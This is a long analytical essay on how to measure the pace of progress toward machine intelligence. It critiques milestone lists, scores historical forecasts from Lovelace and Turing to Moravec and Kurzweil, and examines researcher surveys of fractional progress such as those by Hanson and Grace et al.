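In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner used a much longer list of 7,198 events since the Dark Ages, taken from *The History of Science and Technology* by Bunch and Hellemans. He calculated the number of events per year for every billion people alive and fitted a bell-shaped curve, which peaked in 1873. From this he estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95% by 2038.

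Huebner also counted patents granted to United States residents per head of population, a rate that peaked in 1916. Reason (2005) reports that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999, so it has not declined steadily. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent law changed a good deal over the period.

The decline depends on dividing by population. Putting Huebner's population figures into his fitted formula gives these results:

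| | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 1.6 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Events a year per billion people | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| Events a year in total | 26 | 36 |

The rate per person fell by about 60%, but the total number of events a year rose by about 40%. Huebner says that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. His result describes how productive the average person was and does not show that technology advanced more slowly.

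The count also gives every entry equal weight, so an entry on the transistor counts the same as an entry on one space shuttle flight. Bunch and Hellemans have 37 separate entries for shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argues that removing such minor improvements would make the decline steeper. He may be right, but editors decide how much space each period gets, and they can also describe modern advances too briefly.

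### A list for thinking machines

None of these lists is about thinking machines in particular, so here is a short one covering roughly 1830 to 2000:

- **1834:** Babbage's Analytical Engine, as a design.
- **1854:** George Boole's *The Laws of Thought*, which turns logical reasoning into algebra.
- **1869:** Jevons's logic machine.
- **1912:** The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo's chess automaton, which could win an endgame with a king and rook against a king.
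- **1936:** Alan Turing's paper describing a universal computing machine.
- **1956:** The first AI programs, including one that proved theorems in logic.
- **1997:** Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov.

The gaps are 20, 15, 43, 24, 20 and 41 years. The first three average 26 years and the last three average 28, so this list shows no acceleration.

Three reasonable changes to the list of milestones create some acceleration. Boole's logic and Jevons's machine could count as one milestone, since the machine put that kind of logic into practice. The list should also include MacHack's first chess tournament, in 1967, and the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks.

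Three equally reasonable changes to the list of milestones make progress appear to slow down. Turing's paper and the first AI programs could count as one milestone, since the programs ran on the kind of machine he had described. Ada Lovelace's 1843 program for the Analytical Engine and Hollerith's 1890 tabulator could also reasonably be included.

| List | Gaps (years) | Average of first three | Average of last three |
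|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 15, 43, 24, 20, 41 | 26 | 28 |
| With MacHack and backpropagation | 35, 43, 24, 20, 11, 19, 11 | 34 | 14 |
| With Lovelace and Hollerith | 9, 11, 15, 21, 22, 44, 41 | 12 | 36 |

The measured speed of progress therefore either more than doubles or falls to a third of its earlier level, depending on a few choices that historians could dispute.

Lists this short would be weak evidence even if everyone accepted them. If milestones arrived at random but at a constant average rate, a speed-up as large as the one in the table would appear about 15% of the time, and a slowdown as large about 10% of the time. A list needs about 25 milestones before the average gap between them would halve by chance less than 5% of the time.

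### Why recent events crowd together

The large lists have enough entries to rule out chance, but the same pattern could appear because historians forget older events. Suppose that one notable event happens every year, and that the probability of a historian listing it is 10 divided by its age in years. The historian will list about seven events from 40 to 80 years ago, seven from 20 to 40 years ago, and seven from 10 to 20 years ago, with average gaps of 5.8, 2.9 and 1.4 years. The rate of events appears to double from each period to the next, even though it was constant.

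Schmidhuber raises this objection to his own list, and adds that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence he predicts. He imagines a historian in 1525 looking back on Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. By continuing to halve the gaps, the historian would have put the end of history around 1540.

Modis accepts that forgetting could by itself explain the crowding. He recalls being told that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and wonders whether people in a thousand years will have heard of either. But he argues that the most important milestones should be remembered, and that those since the Renaissance, which largely determine his curve, are too recent for anyone to have forgotten.

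Schmidhuber's example of the historian shows why this reply is not enough. Printing, Columbus's voyage and the Reformation were all recent in 1525, and we still consider them important 500 years later. But the forecast would still have failed, because the historian had picked three events with convenient gaps between them.

People do not always recognise a milestone at the time, though Modis thinks they usually do. Boole's algebra became a milestone in computing only in the 1930s, when engineers found that it could describe electrical switches. A list made in 2026 may therefore leave out something from 2010 that later historians will consider essential. Such omissions would make recent progress look too slow, but people also forget older events, which makes it look too fast, and nobody knows which error is larger.

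### Do independent lists agree?

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that one biased author might produce a false pattern but 15 are unlikely to produce the same one. Modis made a similar argument in 2002, when he said that his 13 sources corroborated one another. The argument is sound only if the sources are independent, and several of them are not:

- Modis compiled one of the 15 lists himself, after studying 12 others.
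- Another is the average of 13 of the other lists. Modis complains that Kurzweil counted it as a separate source.
- Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, supplied his milestones without dates, and Modis added them.
- Two of the lists come from the same 1991 symposium volume.

The remaining authors mostly repeat shared scientific knowledge. Two biologists will put dinosaurs before flowering plants because the fossils appear in that order. Their agreement doesn't show that the two events are equally important, or that nothing equally important happened between them.

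Even the dates vary widely. *Homo sapiens* appears 1.7 million years ago on one list, 500,000 on another and 100,000 on a third. Such errors look small on a logarithmic chart that covers 15 billion years.

The lists also include few events from the period in which people built thinking machines. Apart from entries such as "Us" and "Present", only five of the 15 include any event from the last 200 years, and only three include more than one: Boyer's list, which Modis dated; Modis's own list; and the average that Modis calculated. The evidence that milestones have come faster since 1800 therefore rests largely on Modis's judgement.

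Modis tested his method on another list, by Richard Coren, and got a peak at about 1860. He said this agreed exceptionally well with his own peak of 1990, though he also said the agreement must be partly luck. The two dates are 130 years apart, which is tiny beside the age of the universe but covers most of the history of computing.

His later work did not solve the problem. For the 2025 study he emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but he credits only two of them and two other scientists with suggesting additions. All four had seen his list before they replied. He also took 25 of his 128 entries from ChatGPT, which was trained on the same kind of modern writing that the other authors had read.

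Separate sources can also agree on a decline. According to the Adam Smith Institute, researcher Woodley compared Huebner's series with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* and found a correlation of 0.865. Agreement between lists therefore doesn't settle the matter, because it supports Huebner as well as Kurzweil.

### What a sound count would need

The most important safeguard is to set the rules for what counts as a milestone before looking up any dates. A rule might admit only working machines that did a mental task no earlier machine had done. This rule removes Babbage's design, Boole's book and Turing's paper from the original seven milestones. The remaining four are 43, 44 and 41 years apart, which looks like steady progress. But this rule was chosen after the list was made, and a different one would have changed the result.

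A sound count would also need:

1. **A rule for dates.** The unfinished Analytical Engine could count from its design or not at all. Modis uses the date when society began to feel a milestone's effects, which is much harder to fix than the date of a publication or a demonstration.
2. **A rule for merging.** Someone has to decide in advance whether an idea and the first machine that uses it are one milestone or two.
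3. **Judges who work separately.** They should not see one another's lists or know whether the study is looking for acceleration.
4. **Sources from different periods.** If lists written in 1900, 1950 and 2000 each show events crowding towards the year of writing, the crowding comes from memory. If they all show the same speed-up at the same dates, it is more likely to be real.
5. **Enough milestones.** About 25 is the minimum for detecting a doubling of speed, and smaller changes need more.
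6. **A measure of importance from outside the list.** It could be the amount of skilled work that each advance allowed machines to take over. Without such a measure, a count can show that notable events became more frequent, but not that machines gained ability faster.

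## Estimates by people of the time, 1843 to 1999

Milestone lists depend on what later writers choose to include. Judgements written at the time avoid that problem because nobody can revise them afterwards. But most are vague, and the ones people still quote tend to be badly wrong.

To use an old judgement as evidence about the rate of progress, we need to know what machines the writer had seen, what they were estimating, what rate the estimate implied and what happened afterwards. A remark that gives no date implies no rate, so it can't be a failed forecast, however strange it looks now. The computer scientist Seth Bullock, writing about Babbage and the history of machine intelligence, warns that looking at old work "through modern lenses" can distort what it meant to the people who did it.

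One way to score a dated forecast is to divide the time the predicted feat took by the time the forecaster allowed. If a forecaster allowed 10 years and the feat took 40, the score is 4, and average progress was a quarter as fast as the forecast implied. This holds on any scale of progress because the distance to the feat is the same for the forecast and the outcome, so it cancels out. The score doesn't show whether progress was steady over the 40 years or came almost entirely in the last five.

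### Lovelace in 1843

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of Luigi Menabrea's article on Babbage's Analytical Engine, with long notes of her own. She had seen a working section of the Difference Engine, but no programmable machine existed yet. She wrote that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She also thought it could work on things other than numbers, and might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a suitable form.

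Lovelace's judgements were about one design, the Analytical Engine, and she gave no dates. She was right that a machine could compose music, since a computer at the University of Illinois composed a string quartet in the 1950s. In 1950, Turing replied to her claim that the engine could not originate anything. He suggested that the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe machines could do this, but didn't show that they couldn't.

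Lovelace also wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody before Babbage had seriously proposed building such an engine, or a machine that could think or reason. Four years later, a religious periodical in Michigan announced that a thinking machine had arrived.

### The "thinking machine" of 1847

The notice in the *Primitive Expounder* opens with "A Thinking Machine!" and quotes the editor of the *Common School Advocate*, who had met a man introducing a calculator. Turning its machinery produced correct answers in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the operator promised that it was equally useful for fractions and higher mathematics. The notice raises the possibility that such machines, once improved, might think of a way to remedy all their own defects and "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind".

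An older version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* attributes the passage to R. Thornton, editor of *The Expounder of Primitive Christianity*, which appears to be the same periodical under another title. According to *Some Michigan vital records* (2004), it was an organ of the Universalist Church, published in Jackson and Ann Arbor from 1843 to 1848. A library record for the *Expounder of primitive christianity* lists volume 5 issues from 1848, so the 1847 notice probably appeared in volume 4.

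Wikipedia misleadingly shortens the quotation, making Thornton seem to fear that calculators would do "incalculable injury" in schools. In the fuller text, that is the opinion of the *Common School Advocate*'s editor, and only the speculation about self-improvement is from the *Expounder*. The *Expounder*'s writer was therefore relying on someone else's description of a machine, and part of that description came from the man promoting the machine.

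Nobody can identify the model from what it did, because machines for all four arithmetic operations existed before Thomas de Colmar's arithmometer, as *Making the arithmometer count* points out. Nordhaus estimates that the world had produced only about 110 calculating machines by 1850, so very few of the periodical's readers could have seen one.

The passage is at least half joking in tone. The writer says "who knows" and gives no date for when calculators might start redesigning themselves. A prediction that they would do so within a few years would have been badly wrong, since the cost of calculation barely fell for the rest of the century.

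### Smee's machine the size of London

In 1851 Alfred Smee, surgeon to the Bank of England, published a design for a machine that would reason. Conscious Entities (2016), a blog on the philosophy of mind, explains that Smee thought the brain sorts ideas into a pyramid of categories. He proposed to copy the pyramid in hinged pieces, where an open hinge meant a quality was present and a closed hinge meant it was absent. His Relational Machine would hold a statement and test whether a new fact was consistent with it. His Differential Machine would compare the laws governing a case with the facts.

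Smee didn't expect anyone to build the whole Relational Machine. He calculated that it would cover London and that the mechanical strain would destroy it as soon as anyone used it. It would also be so slow that people would go back to using their brains. History of Information's *Alfred Smee Speculates About a Logic Machine* says that he had no way of building even part of it, but according to Conscious Entities, Smee said he had unfinished models of some parts on his workbench.

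The machine would be so large because the categories multiply at each level of the pyramid. If each splits into two, there are 1,024 categories after ten levels and about a billion after thirty. A machine with a billion hinges was impossible to build in 1851, but the main chip in a modern phone has more than ten billion transistors. Smee's estimate was reasonable for hinges, but he couldn't use it to predict how long size would remain an obstacle, because that depended on technology he had no reason to expect.

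### Butler's comparison with animals

Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch in 1863, he contrasted the progress from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, with the slow progress of animals and plants. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and recommended destroying every machine. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the letter in a timeline of the idea that machine intelligence could threaten humanity's existence.

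Butler developed the argument in *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about a country that has banned advanced machinery. The novel includes a treatise whose writer fears none of the existing machines, only the speed at which they are turning into something different. The writer supposes that conscious beings have existed for 20 million years and points to how far machines have come in the last thousand. Machines would have developed 20,000 times as fast as animals if they had covered the same distance, but they had not, and Butler had no scale on which to measure it.

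Even a correct figure would not show that progress was speeding up, because steady progress can also be thousands of times faster than evolution. Butler also gave no date, writing that machines would surpass us "in the course of ages".

Butler's intentions are also uncertain. *Babbage Meets Darwin* notes that commentators disagree about whether Butler meant the letter to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. Two years later he published another letter that described machines as extensions of the human body, almost the opposite view. He was probably trying out ideas, so neither letter is good evidence of what he expected.

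Some of his contemporaries were more specific about mechanisms. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall described a machine with wheels joined by bands. Each time two wheels turned together, the band between them would tighten, so the machine would learn which events went together. American Heritage's *1873 one hundred and twenty five years ago* quotes an interviewer's report that Babbage thought machines "might be made to find out perfect play at chess". Machines overtook the best human players in 1997, but nobody has proved what perfect play is.

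These ideas did not lead to steady development. In 1914 the Irish inventor Percy Ludgate, who had designed his own analytical engine, wrote that Babbage's seemed almost forgotten and that probably nobody alive understood its details.

### Turing's fifty years

Turing made the first well-known forecast with a clear date. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a human in typed conversation so well that, after five minutes, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly. He had already worked with one of the first stored-program computers, in Manchester.

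Turing thought the program would need about a billion binary digits and that he could write about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits. He considered this too slow and suggested building a machine that could learn as a child does.

Computers reached the predicted memory on time, since a billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, about the memory of an ordinary home computer in 2000. Machines took longer to meet Turing's standard for conversation. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman just met it by fooling a third of the judges at an event at the Royal Society in London, but it pretended to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused many odd answers. A more convincing result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had questioners talk to a person and a machine at the same time, as Turing had proposed.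 The questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

Turing underestimated the storage required. Llama 3.1, another model in the 2025 experiment, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6,500 times the storage he allowed. He was right about learning, since the model learned from examples instead of having its program written by hand.

In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine had a chance in a test with no questions barred. That is more than fifty years later than his forecast for the other test.

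### The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and compose music that critics considered valuable. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. They had built one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

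Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote about programs that improve themselves in September 1966. In the passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, he said that such a program would need some understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. The programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He expected rapid evolution once they could do better. The same idea had appeared in 1847, but Minsky added what was missing. He gave no date, though "not quite" suggests that he thought self-improvement was close.

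He did give one in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. (Conscious Entities dates this to 1977.) *Life* magazine also quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he later denied saying so.

The table scores these forecasts, plus one that Kurzweil made in 1990 by extrapolating from the record of chess programs. It counts a generation as 30 years.

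| Forecast | Made | Due | Achieved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: passes as human for five minutes | 1950 | 2000 | 2014 or 2025 | 1.3 or 1.5 |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1958 | 1968 | 1997 | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1958 | 1968 | 1996 | 3.8 |
| Simon and Newell: valuable music | 1958 | 1968 | About 1997 | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell: psychology as programs | 1958 | 1968 | Not by 2026 | Over 6 |
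| Simon: any work a person can do | 1965 | 1985 | Not by 2026 | Over 3 |
| Minsky: AI substantially solved | 1967 | 1997 | Disputed, but not before the 2020s | At least 1.8 |
| Kurzweil: beats the best chess players | 1990 | 2000 | 1997 | 0.7 |

Some of the achievement dates are debatable. The date for the theorem is 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. But people had posed the problem, and a stricter reading of "discover" or "important" would move the date to the 2020s. The date for music comes from a concert at the University of Oregon, where most of the audience took a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach. They were listeners rather than critics, so the forecast may have come true earlier or later.

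Progress on chess, theorems and music was about a quarter as fast as Simon and Newell expected. They had seen only a few years of AI and had no record of progress to extrapolate from. Kurzweil had decades of results for chess programs, and the date he forecast was three years too late.

### Dreyfus and the first step

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were wrong to treat each early success as a step along a continuous path to human intelligence. By that reasoning, he said, the first person to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the moon.

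His objection matters for measuring rates of progress. A program that goes from no ability to a little in one year seems to improve infinitely fast in percentage terms, but that percentage doesn't show how far the program still has to go or whether the same method can get it there.

The history of machine translation supports Dreyfus's view. In 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM translated more than 60 Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. One of its leaders said useful translation might be three to five years away. The fluent translation systems of the 2010s were neural networks trained on huge numbers of examples, so fluent translation does not seem to have come from writing more rules.

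Chess supports him much less. Deep Blue worked by looking ahead and evaluating positions, as the programs of the 1950s did, and chess programs' ratings rose fairly steadily in between. The approach used in the first programs did eventually beat the world champion, but it took about four times as long as Simon and Newell expected.

Dreyfus also noted in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. This soon changed, and in 1967 the program MacHack beat him.

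### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. In his 1973 report, he compared past promises with results and concluded that the hopes of researchers who entered the field around 1950 and 1960 were still very far from fulfilled in 1972.

The main reason he gave was combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program has to check multiplies with each new fact or move, so methods that work on small problems fail on large ones. Smee had met much the same difficulty with his hinges.

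Some scientists wrote to Lighthill that machines might reach human-level general intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000. Neither happened, so he was right to be suspicious. But he also wrongly expected AI to split over the next 25 years into industrial automation and the study of the brain.

The British government's support for AI fell sharply after the report. Fewer people in Britain then worked on the problem, which probably slowed progress there. Pessimistic judgements can therefore be partly self-fulfilling, and so can optimistic ones, by attracting money.

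### Moravec's robots and animals

In the late 1990s, Moravec quantified the kind of comparison Butler had made. He began with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because researchers had written programs that detect edges and motion roughly as it does. By his estimate, matching it would take 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take roughly 100 million MIPS.

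Scaling down to smaller brains gave him a timetable for general-purpose robots:

| Year | Robots comparable to |
|---|---|
| 2010 | A lizard |
| 2020 | A mouse |
| 2030 | A monkey |
| 2040 | A human |

The first reptiles lived over 300 million years ago, and Moravec allowed 30 years for robots to go from lizard-level to human-level intelligence. At that rate, robots would develop about ten million times as fast as animals did.

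Hardware has easily kept pace with Moravec's forecast. He estimated that matching a mouse's brain would take 100,000 MIPS, and the fastest desktop processors passed that by 2010. By 2025 a $2,000 graphics card could do about 100 trillion calculations a second, roughly his figure for a human brain. But the lizard-like general-purpose robots he forecast for 2010 and the mouse-like ones he forecast for 2020 were not in ordinary use by those dates. His estimate also depends on the assumptions that brain tissue does the same amount of computing per gram everywhere and that suitable programs will follow once the hardware exists.

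Meanwhile, machines learned to write essays and computer programs, which no mouse or monkey can do. Moravec had observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old, which is now called Moravec's paradox. It is a good reason to doubt his timetable, because machines are not acquiring abilities in the order that animals did.

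### Does the false alarm of 1847 count against forecasts today?

Some readers of the 1847 passage conclude that current expectations of self-improving machines must also be far too early. They reason that people were already talking about such machines 180 years ago, so talk of them is no sign that they are close.

That premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose we put the chance of self-improving machines arriving within twenty years at 20%. If people make excited claims about them in every decade, whether or not the machines are near, then hearing another claim should leave our estimate at 20%. It should lower our estimate only if such claims are less common when the machines are near, and the 1847 passage gives no reason to think so.

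The same was true of flight. For centuries, people who expected heavier-than-air flight soon were wrong, until the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years. If the Wrights had looked only at the record of failures, they would have had even less reason to continue.

The flight analogy does not show that today's forecasters are right. People have also announced perpetual motion machines for centuries, and every announcement was false. The Wrights differed because they had evidence from measuring the lift of different wings in a wind tunnel and flying gliders hundreds of times. Present expectations likewise depend on what machines can now do and how fast they are improving, whereas the writer of 1847 had one secondhand report of a calculator.

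### What failed forecasts show about rates

The dated forecasts of 1958 to 1967 are better evidence than the 1847 passage. They show that progress over the following decades was much slower than several leading researchers expected, often by a factor of two to four. They also show that experts in a new field can misjudge how much work remains.

This would be a poor general correction, because multiplying every forecast period by four would have moved Turing's date to 2150 and Kurzweil's chess date to 2030. The sample is also biased, because writers repeat famous failures for decades and rarely quote unremarkable forecasts that came true.

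Later forecasts may also look more accurate than they are, because they have had less time to fail. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Even if that never happens, his score in 2026 cannot exceed 1.1.

Failed forecasts can't show whether progress is steady or accelerating. Suppose two machines start with a score of 1 and both take ten years to reach 1,024, the score needed to match a person. One gains about 102 points a year, and the other doubles its score every year. After seven years, both are three years from success, but the first has covered 70% of the distance and the second only about 12%. A forecast of success in year 3, 5 or 7 would have been equally wrong for both machines.

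## Asking researchers how far their fields have come

Researchers can estimate what share of the distance to human-level ability their field has covered in a stated time, instead of predicting when machines will match people. This is called a fractional-progress estimate. If a field has covered a tenth of the distance in 20 years, it needs another 180 years at the same rate. Researchers can also say whether progress has sped up, which a forecast date can't show.

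In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, applied this method to work on probability in AI. He guessed that the field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in about 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. Looking back 30 years, he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

Hanson prefers this question because researchers have lived through their field's past and can only guess at its future. Katja Grace (2015) explains in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that people who are asked when their own project will finish take an "inside view" and tend to be far too optimistic. Extrapolating from past experience, the "outside view", is usually more accurate.

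### Hanson's survey, 2012 to 2017

Hanson put the same question to about 15 other experts, mostly at conferences and private events. He asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out an area that happened to do well.

| Asked | Expert | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None |
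| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
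| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | – |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that four respondents to Hanson's survey said progress in their field was getting faster, three said it was steady, two said it was slowing, and six gave no answer. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) says that only one respondent observed acceleration. That was correct in December 2014, when only Dollar had reported it, but nobody updated the summary after Kelley, Kautz and Legault answered.

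Among researchers who commented on pace, one of the five who answered up to 2014 saw acceleration, compared with three of the four who answered from 2015 on. All three placed it in the few years before they answered. This would be consistent with a real change in the early 2010s, when neural networks began to take over the field, but nine answers are too few to establish one.

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts calculated a median date of 2392 from his data. In the same years, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts directly for a date. The median answer was between 2040 and 2050, more than three centuries earlier than the date calculated from Hanson's data.

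### How acceleration changes the answer

Researchers typically told Hanson that their field had come 5% of the way in 20 years. At a constant rate, the whole distance would take 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years, leaving 380 years to go.

If the rate has instead been doubling every decade, the second decade brought twice as much progress as the first, so the 5% consists of about 1.7% and 3.3%. If the doubling continues, the next four decades will add 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%, bringing the total to 105%. The field would then reach human level in about 39 more years rather than 380.

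The same calculation for other answers gives these remaining times in years:

| Share covered in 20 years | Constant rate | Rate doubles every 20 years | Rate doubles every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 113 | 62 |
| 5% | 380 | 68 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 49 | 30 |
| 20% | 80 | 32 | 20 |

If the rate of progress doubles every decade, an expert who says the field has come 1% of the way and one who says 20% imply completion dates only 42 years apart. An expert's answer about acceleration therefore matters more than the answer about distance, but six of Hanson's respondents gave no answer about acceleration.

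Even "no acceleration" is ambiguous. A rate of progress that doubles every decade is growing exponentially, and Grace suggests that some researchers may expect steady exponential growth without thinking of it as acceleration. A researcher who answered "5%, no acceleration" in that sense would have meant something much closer to 39 years than to 380.

Hardware growth also makes the constant-rate figure of 380 years unreliable. Going by the growth rates in the computing record, a dollar bought more than ten thousand times as much computing in 2012 as in 1992, and that gain contributed to the 5% of progress made in those years. Nineteen more such periods would multiply price-performance by at least 10⁷⁶, which no physical computer could deliver. Either progress will slow when hardware does and take longer than 380 years, or the remaining 95% needs far less than 19 repeats of that gain and will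 take less time.

### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 and got 352 responses, a rate of 21%. They asked some respondents to picture three points: where their area was when they started working in it, where it was now, and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level ability at its tasks. These respondents then estimated what fraction of the distance from the first point to the last their area had covered.

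AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out the four from researchers who said their area had already reached or passed human level. It extrapolated each answer at a constant rate and counted the years from 2020.

| Time in the area | Respondents | Median years to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |
| All | 107 | 36 |

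The overall figure is about a tenth of the 372 years from Hanson's survey. It also matches the median answer the 2016 respondents gave when asked directly for a date, which was 40 years from 2016, or 36 from 2020. So the two kinds of question can give similar answers, and much of the gap that puzzled Grace in 2015 probably came from differences in who was answering.

Of the respondents, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and 10% said it had been faster in the first half. The median career was only six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016.

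### Why experience makes such a difference

Hanson had questioned only people with at least 20 years in their fields, and he suggested that this explained his longer times. AI Impacts offers two possible reasons. Most of the progress may have been recent, so veterans average it with slow early decades, or newcomers may overestimate the progress they have seen.

Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict when researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task. The difference between veterans and newer researchers appears only when someone extrapolates from past progress.

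Working backwards from the medians suggests another explanation, since researchers seem to have given much the same percentage however long a period they were describing. AI Impacts counted from 2020, so the newcomers' 24 years is 28 years from the survey itself. To produce that figure, someone with five years in an area would have to say that it had covered 15% of the distance in that time. The veterans' figure is 146 years from the survey, and someone with 25 years in an area would also have to say 15% to produce it.

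If that is right, one possibility is that nearly all the progress of 25 years came in the last five. A rate that doubled every decade would not explain the survey's results. In the 5% example, it would lead someone with five years' experience to extrapolate to about 240 years and someone with 20 years' to 380, a much smaller gap than in the survey. The other possibility is that people pick a modest-sounding percentage without much regard to the period, in which case the extrapolation reflects the length of their careers more than progress in AI. The sample has only eight veterans, too few to tell which explanation is right, but a constant-rate extrapolation is wrong in both cases.

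### Samples, units and missing fields

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, complained that earlier surveys had no objective criterion for choosing participants, and gave as an example "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Hanson also asked in conversation, and most answers were close to his own. Grace wondered whether he somehow inspired modesty or agreement. The 2016 survey chose its participants much better. It invited every author at the two conferences, and those who replied differed only slightly from those who didn't in seniority, citations, gender and country. But it covered only machine learning, so it included nobody from knowledge representation or analogical reasoning, two of the fields on Hanson's list.

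The bigger problem is that nobody has defined "5% of the distance", so two experts can agree about every fact and still give different percentages. Cardie said in 2013 that language processing had come 20% of the way in 20 years, and Kautz said 10% in 2016. At a constant rate, Cardie's answer leaves 80 years and Kautz's leaves 180. Kautz and Boi Faltings said that software for constraint satisfaction, which finds solutions that obey a set of rules, had already reached or passed human level 20 years earlier. Rossi, who works on constraint reasoning, said it was 10% of the way there.

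The 2016 answers have a similar inconsistency. People who named machine learning as a whole gave answers that imply human level in 32 years, while people who named a narrower area gave answers that imply 44. Machine learning as a whole can hardly get there before its typical part does. (AI Impacts counts 69 people in the first group and 70 in the second, which is more than the 107 it started with, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.)

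Finally, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median field reached human level, but it admits that some important fields may not have been invented yet. In 2012, nobody could have reported 20 years of progress on large language models. These models now do work that used to belong to several of the fields in Hanson's table, so averaging the fields' separate timetables was probably a mistake.

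### Language, vision and robotics in 2026

Some of the estimates are now old enough to check.

| Estimate | Human level at a constant rate | If the rate doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 20% (Cardie, 2013) | 2093 | 2033 |
| Language, 10% (Kautz, 2016) | 2196 | 2046 |
| Vision, 5% (Meese, 2014) | 2394 | 2053 |
| Robotics, 5% (Legault, 2016) | 2396 | 2055 |
| Grasping, under 1% (Dollar, 2014) | After 3994 | After 2076 |

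The constant-rate dates for language look badly wrong. The best models of 2026 translate, summarise and answer questions about a text at least as well as most people, and these were central aims of the field in the 1990s. The models still make some mistakes that a careful person wouldn't, but it would be hard to argue that they have 70 years to go. Even the accelerating dates look late. The direct forecasts from 2016 did better. Grace and colleagues reported that researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026.

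Meese studies vision in humans, so his 5% may describe how well scientists understand the brain rather than how well machines see. A better comparison is the most impressive demonstration Hanson reported from the 2012 conference, a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 26.7% of the sentences true, and 7.9% described something important in the video. Hanson thought this was good for such a hard problem. General-purpose models now describe most ordinary clips correctly, even though they weren't built specifically for that task.

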